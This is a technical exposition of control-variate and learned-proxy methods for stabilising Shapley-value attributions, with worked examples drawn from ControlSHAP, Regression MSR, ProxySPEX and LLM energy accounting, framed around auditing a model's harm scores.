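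The proxy's contributions have a variance of 0.0625 and a covariance of 0.0583 with the target's, which gives c = 0.933 and ρ² = 0.925. The variance of a single contribution falls from 0.0589 to 0.0044. Most of the original spread came from whether A arrived before or after B, and the correction removes that part completely. The remaining spread comes from C, which the proxy ignores.

With 100 orders, the proxy reduces the standard error for A from 0.024 to 0.0067. The largest difference between two auditors with 100 orders each that still passes the agreement test falls from 0.067 to 0.018. Without the proxy, each auditor would need about 1,325 orders for the same precision.

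B's estimate improves by the same proportion, but C's doesn't improve at all. C's contribution to the proxy is zero in every order, so the proxy's estimate for C is always exact and provides no error to use as a correction. A proxy that works very well for one feature may therefore be no help with another.

The size of the gain depends steeply on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Variance removed | Samples that match 1,000 without a proxy |
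|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 98 |

*Variance Reduction Techniques*, a chapter of Paul Glasserman's textbook on simulation in finance, points out that the benefit falls quickly as the correlation weakens. A correlation of 0.95 cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of ten, but 0.70 cuts it only by a factor of about two. A correlation of 0.5, respectable in many fields, saves just a quarter of the samples. These figures assume that running the proxy takes almost no compute compared with running the target model.

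### Both estimates need the same coalitions

The target and proxy estimates are correlated because they use the same sampled orders. If the auditor draws independent sets of orders for the two, the covariance is zero and so is the best c. Using c = 0.933 anyway would nearly double the variance for A, from 0.0589 to 0.113, because the correction would add the proxy's sampling error instead of cancelling the target's.

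When the auditor fills in removed features from a randomly drawn baseline record, the proxy should use the same record. Otherwise, the model's and proxy's estimates share less of their error.

### When the multiplier comes from the same sample

So far c has been a fixed number, but an auditor rarely knows in advance the covariance needed to choose it. The usual practice, which Goldwasser and Hooker follow, is to estimate c from the sampled contributions. For permutation sampling, the estimate is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of the target's contributions against the proxy's.

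The proof of unbiasedness no longer holds when c is estimated from each rerun's sample. It relied on c being the same in every rerun, so that c times an average error of zero was zero. If the estimated c tends to be larger when P is too high than when P is too low, the corrections no longer average to zero.

The proxy g avoids this bias because A's contribution to it takes only two values, so a straight line can pass exactly through both averages. Szechtman (2003) notes in *Control Variates Techniques for Monte Carlo Simulation* that the bias also vanishes when the two outputs are jointly normal. It does appear with a worse proxy that treats the plea for politeness as increasing harm. This proxy gives 0.2 if B is present, 0.3 more if A and B both are, and 0.2 more if all three are. Suppose the auditor draws only two orders, fits the line through them, and skips the correction when both give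 the same proxy contribution. Averaged over every possible pair of draws, the adjusted estimate for A is 0.267 instead of 0.233.

An audit would use many more than two orders. With 100, the bias in this example is about 0.0006, while the standard error is 0.013. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias hardly matters for samples of a reasonable size. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) also describes the bias as often small and quick to fall.

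Estimating c also loses a little of the variance reduction. For normally distributed outputs and one proxy, Szechtman's formula multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3), an increase of 11% at 12 samples and 1% at 100. The increase is larger if the auditor corrects with many proxies at once. With twenty proxies and 100 samples, it would be 26%. Glynn and Szechtman (2002) prove in *Some New Perspectives on the Method of Control Variates* that the loss disappears as the sample grows, for any estimate of c that converges to the best value.

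An auditor who wants no bias at all has several ways to get there. The simplest is to fix c at 1. The formula then becomes

adjusted = P* + (T − P),

so the proxy supplies most of the answer and sampling only has to estimate what the proxy misses. Witter and colleagues use this form, which works because Shapley values add up across games. For A it leaves a variance of 0.0047, against 0.0044 with the best c. It can backfire with a badly scaled proxy, as the tenfold version of g did, and it helps only if the best c is above one half.

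Fixing c at 1 for every feature also keeps the sum of the adjusted shares at v(all) − v(none) when all the features share the same sampled orders, because the proxy's errors cancel across features. Giving each feature its own c can change that sum.

In *Variance Reduction*, Botev and Ridder suggest estimating c from a pilot run. If the auditor then leaves the pilot orders out of the final estimate, c does not depend on the remaining orders, so the proof applies again. To use every order, the auditor can instead split the sample in half, estimate c in each half, apply each estimate to the other half and average the two results. In *The Last Expectation*, Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026) use this split to estimate how much a measurement is worth to an engineer deciding whether to repair a structure. *CV4Quantum* (2025), a paper on quantum computing, describes a finer version that calculates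 a separate c for each sample from all the others.

In an audit, picking one of these beforehand probably matters more than which one the auditor picks. An auditor who tries several values of c on the same sample and reports the result they like best reintroduces the problem of choosing a seed by its result.

### A recent use, with c fixed at 1

*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) applies the method to electricity use. A server running a language model handles many users' requests together, in a series of steps, and its graphics processors report only their total energy use. The paper divides that total among the requests by Shapley value. Requests take the place of features, and v(S) is the energy it would take to serve only the requests in S.

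Their measurements showed that each step uses some shared energy, mostly to read the model's weights from memory, plus some for each request in the step. If the steps always stayed as the server's log recorded them, a request's Shapley value would be an even share of the shared energy from each of its steps, plus the energy it used individually. This formula is the proxy, and it requires no sampling.

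On a busy server, though, requests arrive and finish at different times, and removing one changes when the others run. A more faithful value function replays the server's scheduling for each coalition, but its Shapley values have no such formula. Luo and colleagues therefore draw random orders, compute each request's marginal contribution both in the replay and on the logged steps, and add the average difference to the value given by the formula.

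They tested this on stretches of traffic with 16 to 128 requests, measuring error as the sum of the absolute errors divided by the total energy. With the control variate, it took between 1 and 2,446 pairs of orders, each an order and its reverse, to get within 0.010 of the answer that unlimited sampling would give. Sampling the replay directly would have taken 4.3 to 870 times as many pairs. If the number of pairs needed is proportional to the variance, the control variate removed between 77% and 99.9% of the variance.

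Luo and colleagues report that the control variate helped little in a different setup, where a router sent each request to the less busy of two machines. Removing one request could move later requests to the other machine, so the logged steps no longer tracked the replay and the proxy lost its correlation with the target. The estimate was still unbiased. Their best results also rely on a physical regularity they could measure beforehand, and a toxicity score may have no comparable regularity.

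### What makes a proxy usable

The auditor must be able to run the proxy on the same coalitions as the target model. This is trivial for g, because its only input is which segments are present. If a proxy requires a complete input, the auditor must first fill in the absent segments with the same baseline used for the target model.

The proxy's own Shapley values also have to be known or easy to compute, which rules out many otherwise attractive candidates. A smaller language model might imitate the target closely, but with fifty prompt segments its exact Shapley values are as infeasible to compute as the target's. A function made of single-segment and pairwise effects has Shapley values that are easy to compute for any number of segments, because each segment gets its own effect plus half of every pairwise effect it belongs to. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for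 Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, stress that the proxy need not be a correct model of the target. They also warn that a very flexible proxy fitted to a small number of scored coalitions can be unstable.

If the proxy takes much less compute to run than the target, the auditor can estimate an unknown P* from a separate, far larger sample of proxy runs, which adds a little variance. Botev and Ridder call this two-level Monte Carlo. By their formula, a proxy that uses a hundredth of the target's compute and has a correlation of 0.95 with it reduces the compute needed for a given precision to about 17% of what plain sampling needs, compared with about 10% when P* is already known. Luo and colleagues did something similar when they checked their method against energy measured on real hardware. They could measure only 50 pairs of orders on a busy server, but they used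 the replay as the proxy and estimated its Shapley values from 2,000 pairs run on an ordinary processor.

The proxy also has to correlate with the target for each feature. The auditor can estimate this correlation, ρ, from the paired contributions in a pilot of perhaps 50 orders before committing to a full run. If ρ is around 0.3 for the leading features, the correction will save about 90 samples in every thousand, and building the proxy may well take more work than running those samples.

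## How does ControlSHAP build its proxy, and how much did it stabilise attributions?

Goldwasser and Hooker released ControlSHAP in October 2023 and published it in the proceedings of a 2024 conference on explainable AI. Its proxy is a Taylor expansion of the target model, a simple polynomial with the same value and slopes as the model at the audited input. In their experiments, this proxy removed up to 94% of the sampling variance for logistic regression, but at most 24% for random forests trained on real data.

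A first-order expansion uses only the slopes, so it is linear, while a second-order expansion adds curvature. Which one ControlSHAP uses depends on how the auditor fills in the removed features. The proxy is second-order if the auditor draws their values from the data without regard to the remaining features, and first-order if the auditor draws values that are plausible given the remaining features, so that a high income tends to come with a high credit limit. These two ways of filling in features define different value functions with different exact Shapley values, so an auditor should choose between them before considering sampling variance.

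### Filling in features without regard to the rest

For one audited input, the procedure goes like this:

1. Compute the model's slope in each feature at that input, and the rate at which each slope changes as each feature changes. These numbers define the quadratic proxy.
2. Draw coalitions and fill in the removed features with values from the data.
3. Run the target model and the proxy on the same completed inputs, and estimate Shapley values for both, using either permutation sampling or KernelSHAP.
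4. Compute the proxy's exact Shapley values from a formula.
5. Estimate the multiplier c for each feature, and subtract c times the proxy's error from the target's estimate.

The formula in step 4 is the paper's first theorem. For feature j it gives

P*ⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) − ½ Σₖ fⱼₖ(xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ) − ½ Σₖ fⱼₖσⱼₖ.

Here fⱼ is the slope in feature j at the audited input, and fⱼₖ is the rate at which that slope changes with feature k. Feature j has the value xⱼ at the audited input and the average μⱼ in the data, and its covariance with feature k is σⱼₖ. Both sums run over all the features, including j.

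Suppose a credit model computes the log odds of default as 0.5u + 0.3d + 0.4ud, where u is utilization and d is past delinquency. Both variables have mean zero, and their covariance is 0.5. A refused applicant has u = 2 and d = 1, so their log odds are 2.1.

| | First term | Second term | Third term | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 1.8 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| Delinquency | 1.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

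The first term multiplies the applicant's distance from the average by the slope at the applicant's own record. That slope is steep partly because the other feature is also high, so each feature's first term includes the whole joint effect of 0.8. Together the two first terms add up to 2.9, which counts the joint effect twice. The second term corrects this by subtracting half of the joint effect from each feature. Because utilization and delinquency tend to be high together, randomly drawn records have average log odds of 0.2, and the third term subtracts half of that from each feature. The two values then sum to 1.9, the difference between 2.1 and 0.2.

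This model is quadratic, so the expansion is exact and the correction would remove all the sampling error. For most models, the expansion is only approximate.

The third term should include covariances between different features only if the auditor fills in all the removed features from the same randomly drawn record. Drawing each feature from its own column breaks the link between utilization and delinquency. The average log odds of a filled-in record are then zero, and the correct value for utilization is 1.4. Using 1.3 with c = 1 would make every adjusted estimate 0.1 too low, in every rerun. Goldwasser and Hooker describe sampling from marginal distributions, which could mean either procedure, so an audit report should state which one it used. The means and covariances should also come from the same pool of records as the baseline.

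### Filling in features that move together

In the other version, the auditor assumes that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution. Under that assumption, the average of a missing feature, given the known ones, is an ordinary linear regression prediction. A linear proxy needs nothing more than those averages. The second theorem gives its Shapley values as

P*ⱼ = ∇f(x)ᵀ Dⱼ (x − μ),

where ∇f(x) is the list of slopes at the audited input, x − μ is the list of the input's distances from the averages, and Dⱼ is a square matrix with one row and one column per feature.

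If the record were revealed one feature at a time, with the rest guessed by regression, each new feature would change the guess. Dⱼ contains the change that feature j would make, averaged over all the orders in which the features could appear. Multiplying Dⱼ by the slopes turns that change in the guess into a change in the score.

Suppose a model's log odds equal utilization and ignore delinquency. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the applicant has a value of 2 on both. Revealing utilization first raises the expected log odds from 0 to 2, and delinquency then adds nothing. Revealing delinquency first raises the expected log odds to 1, and utilization then adds the other 1. Averaging the two orders gives utilization 1.5 and delinquency 0.5. Delinquency gets a quarter of the credit because it carries information about utilization, even though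 the model ignores it. With the other value function, delinquency would get zero.

The number of coalitions needed to compute Dⱼ doubles with every extra feature, so the auditor has to estimate Dⱼ by sampling when the data has many features. But Dⱼ depends only on the correlations in the data, so the auditor can reuse it for every input. A bank that explains thousands of refusals therefore computes it only once, though reuse doesn't help someone investigating a single output.

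The normal distribution matters here only because it makes the regression predictions linear, and Goldwasser and Hooker note that a wider family of distributions, including the multivariate t, also does this. Categorical features such as occupation or month fit the normal distribution badly. Goldwasser and Hooker mention deriving binary features by thresholding normal ones, but they did not pursue it.

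### Models without usable slopes

A random forest's output is constant except where it jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and its Taylor expansion is flat. For these models, Goldwasser and Hooker used finite differences, which divide the change in output by a sizeable change in one feature. They changed each numeric feature by one standard deviation and swapped the observed values of categorical features. They suspect that tuning the steps would improve the results, but they wanted to test a default that takes little effort.

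A badly chosen step lowers the correlation but doesn't bias the estimate, because the formulas hold for any linear or quadratic function, however its coefficients were obtained. Estimating every slope and every pairwise change in slope adds a modest amount of computation, 231 model runs for 20 numeric features.

### Estimating the multiplier

With permutation sampling, the multiplier can be calculated directly from the paired marginal contributions. KernelSHAP produces only one regression result per run, so Goldwasser and Hooker tried three other ways to calculate the multiplier.

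The bootstrap, with 200 redraws in the experiments, measures how the two sets of Shapley values vary together. The least-squares method estimates the noise in each coalition's score by filling in the removed features ten times, then calculates how much of that noise passes through the regression. The two methods gave nearly the same variances and covariances, and the main experiments use least squares because it takes somewhat less computing time.

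The grouped method failed. It splits the sampled coalitions into groups, runs KernelSHAP on each, and scales down the variation between groups to estimate variance. With 20 groups, that estimate is typically off by about a third, even if the values are normally distributed. Goldwasser and Hooker report that the resulting multipliers were sometimes so wrong that the corrected estimates varied more than the original ones. More groups might have helped, but splitting 1,000 coalitions into 20 groups already leaves only 50 for each regression, and a regression with too few coalitions has no unique solution.

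The least-squares method counts only the noise from filling in features and leaves out the variation from drawing different coalitions, a weakness that matters more for prompts than for tables. Goldwasser and Hooker justify the omission by pointing out that KernelSHAP has little bias, but an estimator with little bias can still vary a great deal from one sample of coalitions to the next. The omission evidently did little harm in their experiments, since the bootstrap includes both kinds of variation and gave similar answers. With a fixed baseline, such as deleting prompt segments, a deterministic model has no filling-in noise, so the least-squares formula divides zero by zero and the auditor should use the bootstrap.

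### How much variance it removed

The experiments used four real datasets (German Credit, a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, census incomes and breast cancer subtypes) and one simulated dataset. The simulated data had ten normally distributed features, each correlated at 0.5 with one other feature and 0.25 with another. On each dataset, Goldwasser and Hooker trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network with 50 units in its hidden layer.

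The ControlSHAP experiments used 40 test inputs per dataset and estimated each input's Shapley values 50 times, with and without the correction. Every estimate used 1,000 sampled coalitions. KernelSHAP used ten fill-ins per coalition, or 10,000 model runs per estimate. Permutation sampling repeats the work for each feature, so 20 features take 40,000 runs.

The table shows the share of variance that the correction removed from KernelSHAP estimates. The first number in each cell is for the quadratic proxy with independently drawn features, and the second is for the linear proxy with correlated ones. Each figure is the median over the five features with the highest Shapley values, averaged over the 40 inputs.

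| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% / 87% | 80% / 87% | 14% / 22% |
| Breast cancer | 87% / 94% | 86% / 92% | 14% / 17% |
| Bank marketing | 84% / 69% | 25% / 40% | 4% / 1% |
| Census income | 3% / 59% | −1% / 51% | 7% / 3% |
| Simulated | 24% / 51% | 22% / 51% | 37% / 54% |

Removing 94% of the variance makes 1,000 coalitions as informative as about 16,700 without the correction. The best result for a random forest on real data was a 24% reduction, with permutation sampling on German Credit, which makes 1,000 coalitions as informative as about 1,300. Results with permutation sampling followed a similar pattern to those with KernelSHAP overall, though individual results differed a lot. For the neural network on German Credit with independently drawn features, the correction removed 55% of the variance with permutation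 sampling and 80% with KernelSHAP.

The correction also stabilised estimates for less important features. For logistic regression on German Credit, it removed roughly 80 to 95% of the variance on average, for features whose Shapley values differed by several orders of magnitude. For the most important feature in the bank data, 100 corrected samples gave about as stable an estimate as 1,000 uncorrected ones.

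The logistic-regression column overstates how much a credit auditor would gain. Goldwasser and Hooker must have explained the model's probabilities, because logistic regression is linear in log odds and the expansion would have removed all the variance if they had explained those instead. An auditor who measures harm in log odds can skip sampling for a logistic regression and use the exact formula for linear models.

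Goldwasser and Hooker suggest that neural networks did worse with independently drawn features because their slopes and curvatures can be steep, which throws off a quadratic proxy. This can't be the whole explanation. A logistic regression is about as smooth as a classifier can be, and on the census data its figure was still only 3%. Part of the trouble may be the distance between the audited input and the records that replace its features. Take an applicant with log odds of 2, which is a default probability of 0.88, and let the filled-in values lower the log odds:

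| Log odds after filling in | True probability | Linear proxy | Quadratic proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.46 | −0.18 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | −1.19 |

The quadratic proxy is very accurate near the original record but very inaccurate farther away, where the linear proxy is crude but has smaller errors. Filling in values that are plausible given the remaining features also tends to keep the completed record closer to the original. Either effect could explain why the linear proxy with correlated features did so much better on the census data, but the experiments can't separate them because the proxy and the value function changed together. A linear proxy with independently drawn features would be easy to test, because the first theorem still applies with every fⱼₖ set to zero.

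An auditor can estimate the reduction in variance from the squared correlation between the two estimates, using the same covariances as for the multiplier. In the two combinations of dataset and model that the paper plots, these predictions closely matched the reductions across the 50 runs.

### Why rankings improved less

Goldwasser and Hooker compared two runs by adding up how many places each feature moved in the ranking. In one setting, with KernelSHAP and correlated features, the correction cut the average total from about 60 places to about 20. Two random orderings of 20 features differ by 133 places on average. With 20 features, the correction would reduce the average movement from about three places per feature to about one.

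The reduction in rank changes was usually smaller than the reduction in variance. Two features swap places when the error in their difference is larger than the gap between them. If small and large gaps are about equally common, the number of swaps is proportional to the standard error, which is the square root of the variance. Removing 75% of the variance halves the standard error, so it should remove about half of the rank changes. The published figures follow this rule fairly well, as these KernelSHAP results for logistic regression show:

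| Dataset and features | Variance removed | Standard error removed | Rank changes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, independent | 94% | 76% | 67% |
| Breast cancer, correlated | 94% | 76% | 71% |
| Bank marketing, independent | 84% | 60% | 43% |
| Census income, correlated | 59% | 36% | 30% |
| Simulated, correlated | 51% | 30% | 27% |

The square-root rule is off by more than 11 percentage points in only three of the 60 combinations of dataset, model, estimator and value function, and the bank row above has the largest error. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the variance figures cover five features per input, while the rank changes cover all of them. Goldwasser and Hooker also point out that a ranking that never changed can't become more stable, however much the variance falls.

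Summing the changes in rank gives every rank equal weight, so a swap between the two least important features counts as much as a swap between the top two, although only a swap at the top could change a refusal notice. The paper does not report how often two runs agreed on the top feature or the top five.

Goldwasser and Hooker later developed ranking tests that could answer that question. They suggest combining the tests with ControlSHAP but don't report trying it. On German Credit, where the tests often could not verify even which feature ranked first, ControlSHAP removed 84% of the variance for a neural network, using permutation sampling and correlated features. A reduction of that size would divide each standard error by 2.5, so a lead of 0.8 standard errors would become a lead of 2 and just pass the test at the 5% level. However, the 84% is an average, and the proxy may work less well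 on the inputs with the least certain rankings.

### Did the corrected values stay unbiased?

All of these results measure how much the estimates varied between runs, not how far they were from the true Shapley values. Goldwasser and Hooker treat the two as equivalent based on theory rather than a comparison with exact values. In theory, the corrected estimates are unbiased, apart from the small effects of KernelSHAP and of estimating c.

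Checking that the corrected values add up to v(all) − v(none) would be easy but weak, because errors in individual features can cancel. If segment A's value in the three-segment prompt were 0.1 too high and segment B's 0.1 too low, the total would still be 0.6, yet the two would nearly trade places. The check would still catch an error that pushes every feature's value in the same direction.

Sampling is a likely source of this kind of error in ControlSHAP, because the auditor may have to estimate the matrices Dⱼ from a sample of orders when features are correlated. In every order, the features' changes to the guess add up to the complete record. If all the matrices come from the same sampled orders, the proxy's Shapley values therefore have the correct total, no matter how small the sample is.

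For the model that ignores delinquency, suppose the auditor happens to sample only the order in which utilization comes first. The formula then gives proxy values of 2 for utilization and 0 for delinquency, instead of the correct 1.5 and 0.5. With c = 1, every corrected estimate would be 0.5 too high for utilization and 0.5 too low for delinquency. The runs would still agree closely, and they would pass the check on the total because both pairs of values add up to 2. An independent rerun therefore needs freshly computed matrices, or at least evidence that a larger sample of orders would not change them.

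Two stronger tests are possible. The first is to average the corrected and uncorrected estimates for each feature over the 50 runs per input and check whether the two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments already produced the numbers for this. The second is to use a problem small enough to solve exactly, as Witter and colleagues did when they tested their own estimators. For datasets with fewer than 30 features, they scored every coalition of a neural network's inputs, using a fixed baseline, and measured each estimator's error against the exact Shapley values. They compared their methods with permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and a refinement called Leverage SHAP, but not with ControlSHAP.

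### From small tables to harmful outputs

The real datasets in the ControlSHAP experiments have between 12 and 20 features. With a fixed baseline, an auditor could score all 4,096 coalitions of the census data's 12 features in less than half the 10,000 model runs that one KernelSHAP estimate used. The experiments drew random records instead, so an exact answer would take more runs, but the models were small enough to run thousands of times with little computation. The experiments show that a Taylor proxy can work very well on problems of this size. Reducing the number of runs would matter far more for a large language model, but the experiments provide no evidence for models of that kind.

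As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply ControlSHAP to a harm score, a language model or an actual audit. The closest example is the German Credit experiment, because wrongful refusal of credit is a harm an auditor might investigate. But Goldwasser and Hooker trained their own models on that dataset rather than examining a lender's.

Research on harmful text has used other tools. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* used integrated gradients and sorted the words of each prompt into only two groups, high and low attribution. Naudot and colleagues compute Shapley values for language models without a Taylor proxy, as does *Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains how language models read financial text. It considers cases where the model outputs a measure of risk, which is similar in form to a harm score, and lists the amount of computation required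 as a notable limitation.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) took learned proxies further beyond tabular data by applying one to CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. It explained 200 image–caption pairs, each divided into about 60 to 72 parts, with budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 model calls. The proxy gave better explanations than the regression method it replaced, judged by how the match score changed as parts of the input were added or deleted. Because of that test, and because the attributions were for pairs of parts under a different division rule, the Banzhaf index, the result is little evidence of how closely two auditors' Shapley values would agree.

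For language models, researchers have also reduced variance by repeating measurements. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) divides the value of a summary among its source documents, using a language model to write and grade the summaries. Grading each summary three times instead of once cut the average variance of the Shapley values from 0.158 to 0.079. Going beyond four gradings brought only marginal further improvement.

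## Where can a proxy come from when the auditor has no gradients?

A Taylor proxy needs the target model's gradients, but an auditor who queries a language model through a paid API sees only its replies. Gradients also describe small changes to the input, and deleting a segment from a prompt is a large change. The auditor can instead learn a proxy from the coalitions that the audit scores anyway, or use a smaller, cheaper language model as the proxy and run it on the same prompts.

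### Learning a proxy from the audit's own queries

Witter and colleagues call their version of the first approach Regression MSR. The last three letters stand for maximum sample reuse, an older estimator that counts every score toward every feature. It starts by rearranging Shapley's formula so that each coalition appears only once:

φᵢ = Σ aᵢ(S) v(S).

If S contains feature i, the weight aᵢ(S) is (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!. If it doesn't, the weight is −s! (n − s − 1)! / n!. An auditor who draws coalition S with probability D(S) can estimate the sum by averaging aᵢ(S) v(S) / D(S) over the draws.

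On its own, this estimator is very noisy because it weights whole scores instead of taking differences between neighboring coalitions. For segment A of the three-segment prompt, with all eight coalitions equally likely, an estimate from one scored coalition has a variance of 0.452. An estimate from one order in permutation sampling has a variance of 0.0589 and needs only two scores.

A proxy removes most of that noise, because the auditor then has to sample only what the proxy gets wrong. Take the proxy g from before, which gives 0.2 for the topic and another 0.5 for the topic and the angry persona together:

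| Coalition | Weight for A | Target score | Proxy score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1/6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | −1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1/6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | −1/3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The weighted residuals sum to −0.017. Adding that to A's known value in the proxy, 0.25, gives the correct 0.233. The variance of a single draw falls from 0.452 to 0.011, since six of the eight residuals are zero.

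In a real audit nobody hands the auditor g, so Regression MSR learns it:

1. Draw coalitions at random and score each one with the target model.
2. Split them into ten parts.
3. Set one part aside. Fit a simple model to the other nine that predicts the harm score from which features are present.
4. Compute the fitted model's Shapley values exactly.
5. For each coalition in the part set aside, subtract the fitted model's prediction from the target's score.
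6. Estimate the Shapley values of these residuals with the weights above, and add them to the values from step 4.
7. Do the same for each of the other nine parts, and average the ten answers.

This is a control variate with the multiplier c fixed at 1. The simple model can be a collection of decision trees or a linear model, whose coefficients are its Shapley values.

Trees also allow an exact calculation in step 4, because each leaf requires certain features to be present and others to be absent. Let a be the number that must be present and b the number that must be absent. Each feature that must be present gets the leaf's value times (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!, and each that must be absent gets minus the value times a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!. For example, a leaf with value 0.6 that requires the topic (A) and the persona (B) but no plea for politeness (C) gives 0.1 each to A and B, and −0.2 to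 C. Adding up the leaves gives the Shapley values of the whole collection of trees, however many features there are.

The tree version draws very small and very large coalitions more often than mid-sized ones, as KernelSHAP does, but the difference is smaller. With ten features, it is 42 times as likely to draw a given one-feature coalition as a given five-feature coalition, compared with 70 times for KernelSHAP.

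If the auditor always scores the empty and the full coalition, the shares still add up to v(all) − v(none), however bad the proxy is.

### Why the correction needs fresh coalitions

The proxy should be corrected on coalitions it was not fitted to, because a fitted model makes smaller errors on the data it was fitted to than on other data. This means setting some coalitions aside, even though each score costs money and using all of them for both steps would be simpler.

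In an extreme case of this problem, the auditor scores four of the eight coalitions, chosen at random, and fits a proxy so flexible that it reproduces those four scores exactly and predicts their average for the other four. All four residuals are zero, so the correction does nothing. Over the 70 possible samples of four coalitions, A's estimate averages 0.100, but its true value is 0.233. The average estimates for B and C are also 3/7 of their true values.

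Now suppose the auditor fits the proxy to two of the four coalitions and corrects it on the other two. The held-out pair represents all six coalitions not used in the fit, so each residual counts three times. The estimate then averages exactly 0.233. Any single estimate from so few coalitions will still be poor, but the estimator is no longer biased.

The factor of three excludes the two coalitions used for fitting, whose residuals are zero. If each held-out residual counted four times, as though the pair represented all eight coalitions, those two would wrongly be assigned the pair's larger errors, and the average would be 0.300. Witter and colleagues adjust for this when they sample distinct coalitions. An auditor who samples with replacement doesn't need the adjustment, because a held-out draw can then land on a coalition used to fit the proxy.

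Cross-fitting swaps the parts around so that every coalition is used for fitting in some rounds and for correction in another. For tree proxies, it gave the smaller error in 90 of 112 combinations of dataset and averaging rule (Shapley's and several alternatives), and skipping it typically made the squared error 1.8 times as large. Cross-fitting took between 2.6 and 9.9 times as long to compute, but the extra time matters little when every score requires a reply from a large language model.

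If the auditor fits and corrects a linear proxy on the same coalitions, the correction for Shapley values is exactly zero, and the procedure becomes Leverage SHAP, a refinement of KernelSHAP that chooses its coalitions more carefully. Cross-fitting removes the bias of Leverage SHAP but adds some noise. Across eight datasets, the cross-fitted linear version had 17% more squared error than Leverage SHAP on average, though it had less error on three of them.

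### How accurate were the learned proxies?

Witter and colleagues tested the method on eight data tables with 12 to 101 features. They used neural networks on the four smaller tables, where they could score every coalition, and random forests on the four larger ones, because their tree algorithm can compute a forest's exact Shapley values. Each estimator got 40 queries per feature. They measured the squared error across all the Shapley values, divided by the squared size of the true values.

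The table gives each competing method's average error as a multiple of the cross-fitted tree version's. "Permutation SHAP" is the permutation sampling method in the widely used SHAP software package.

| Dataset | Features | Permutation SHAP | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 12 | 245 | 90 | 31 |
| Forest Fires | 13 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Real Estate | 15 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
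| Bike Sharing | 16 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Independent | 60 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 79 | 802 | 393 | 279 |
| Communities (crime rates) | 101 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Average error over all eight | | 11 | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Bike Sharing alone accounts for more than half of the tree version's average error, so the average in the bottom row is a poor guide to the other datasets. The tree version was less accurate than Leverage SHAP on Real Estate, but every method was accurate to about 0.01% there, so the choice didn't matter. On Independent, the tree version was barely better than Leverage SHAP.

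The cross-fitted estimates are unbiased, so their squared error comes entirely from sampling variance, which makes two auditors disagree. Cutting the variance by a factor of 11 shrinks the typical gap between two auditors by a factor of 3.3. But the gaps were already small. At 40 queries per feature, the average errors correspond to about 3.8% of the size of the true values for Permutation SHAP, 3.0% for KernelSHAP, 2.1% for Leverage SHAP and 1.2% for trees. Differences this small would matter little except when two features are nearly tied.

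The results for the larger tables probably overstate how well the method would work on a language model, since a random forest should be easier for a collection of trees to approximate than a language model is. The results for neural networks are a better guide, and they ranged from a 31-fold improvement over Leverage SHAP to slightly worse performance.

The other weakness is the query budget. At 40 queries per feature, a prompt with fifty segments needs 2,000 replies, and a tree model fitted to a few hundred scores may not have learned much. Witter and colleagues report that their tree version does worse than KernelSHAP at small budgets but better at larger ones, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The linear version stops improving relative to other methods once its linear fit is as good as it can get.

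### Trees fitted to language models, without a correction

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) masks random sets of words or sentences, records the language model's output for each masked text, and fits boosted trees directly to those outputs. It then rewrites the trees as a sum of effects, each belonging to a group of words, and keeps only the largest. About 200 effects were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

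The method works because language models seem to combine words in a fairly orderly way. In sentiment and image-captioning tasks, when a group of features had a large joint effect, the groups left after dropping one member also had large effects more than 80% of the time. Trees suit this pattern because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as its predecessor, SPEX, and predicted the model's outputs roughly 15 to 25% better than a linear fit did. The smallest budget for a 256-word film review was still about 4,100 queries.

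ProxySPEX reports the trees' attributions with no residual correction. Any error in the trees therefore carries over into the result, and an independent rerun can reproduce the same error.

ProxySPEX's sampling is likely to cause errors in Shapley values because its trees see hardly any texts that are almost empty or almost complete. If each word of a 256-word text has an even chance of staying, nearly every masked text keeps between 104 and 152 words, but Shapley's formula gives the same total weight to every coalition size. An auditor could repair this by using the trees as a proxy, scoring a fresh sample with more very small and very large coalitions, and adding the correction from Regression MSR. Witter and colleagues note that ProxySPEX beats KernelSHAP up to about five queries per feature, where their own method struggles, so the combination might be worth trying when queries are limited.

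### Which coalitions to score

All these methods draw coalitions by a rule fixed in advance. Liu, Lee and colleagues, in their work on first-order efficiency, show that the rule and the proxy together determine the error. For many estimators, once the sample is reasonably large, the squared error for feature i is close to

(1/m) × the variance of aᵢ(S) [v(S) − h(S)] / D(S),

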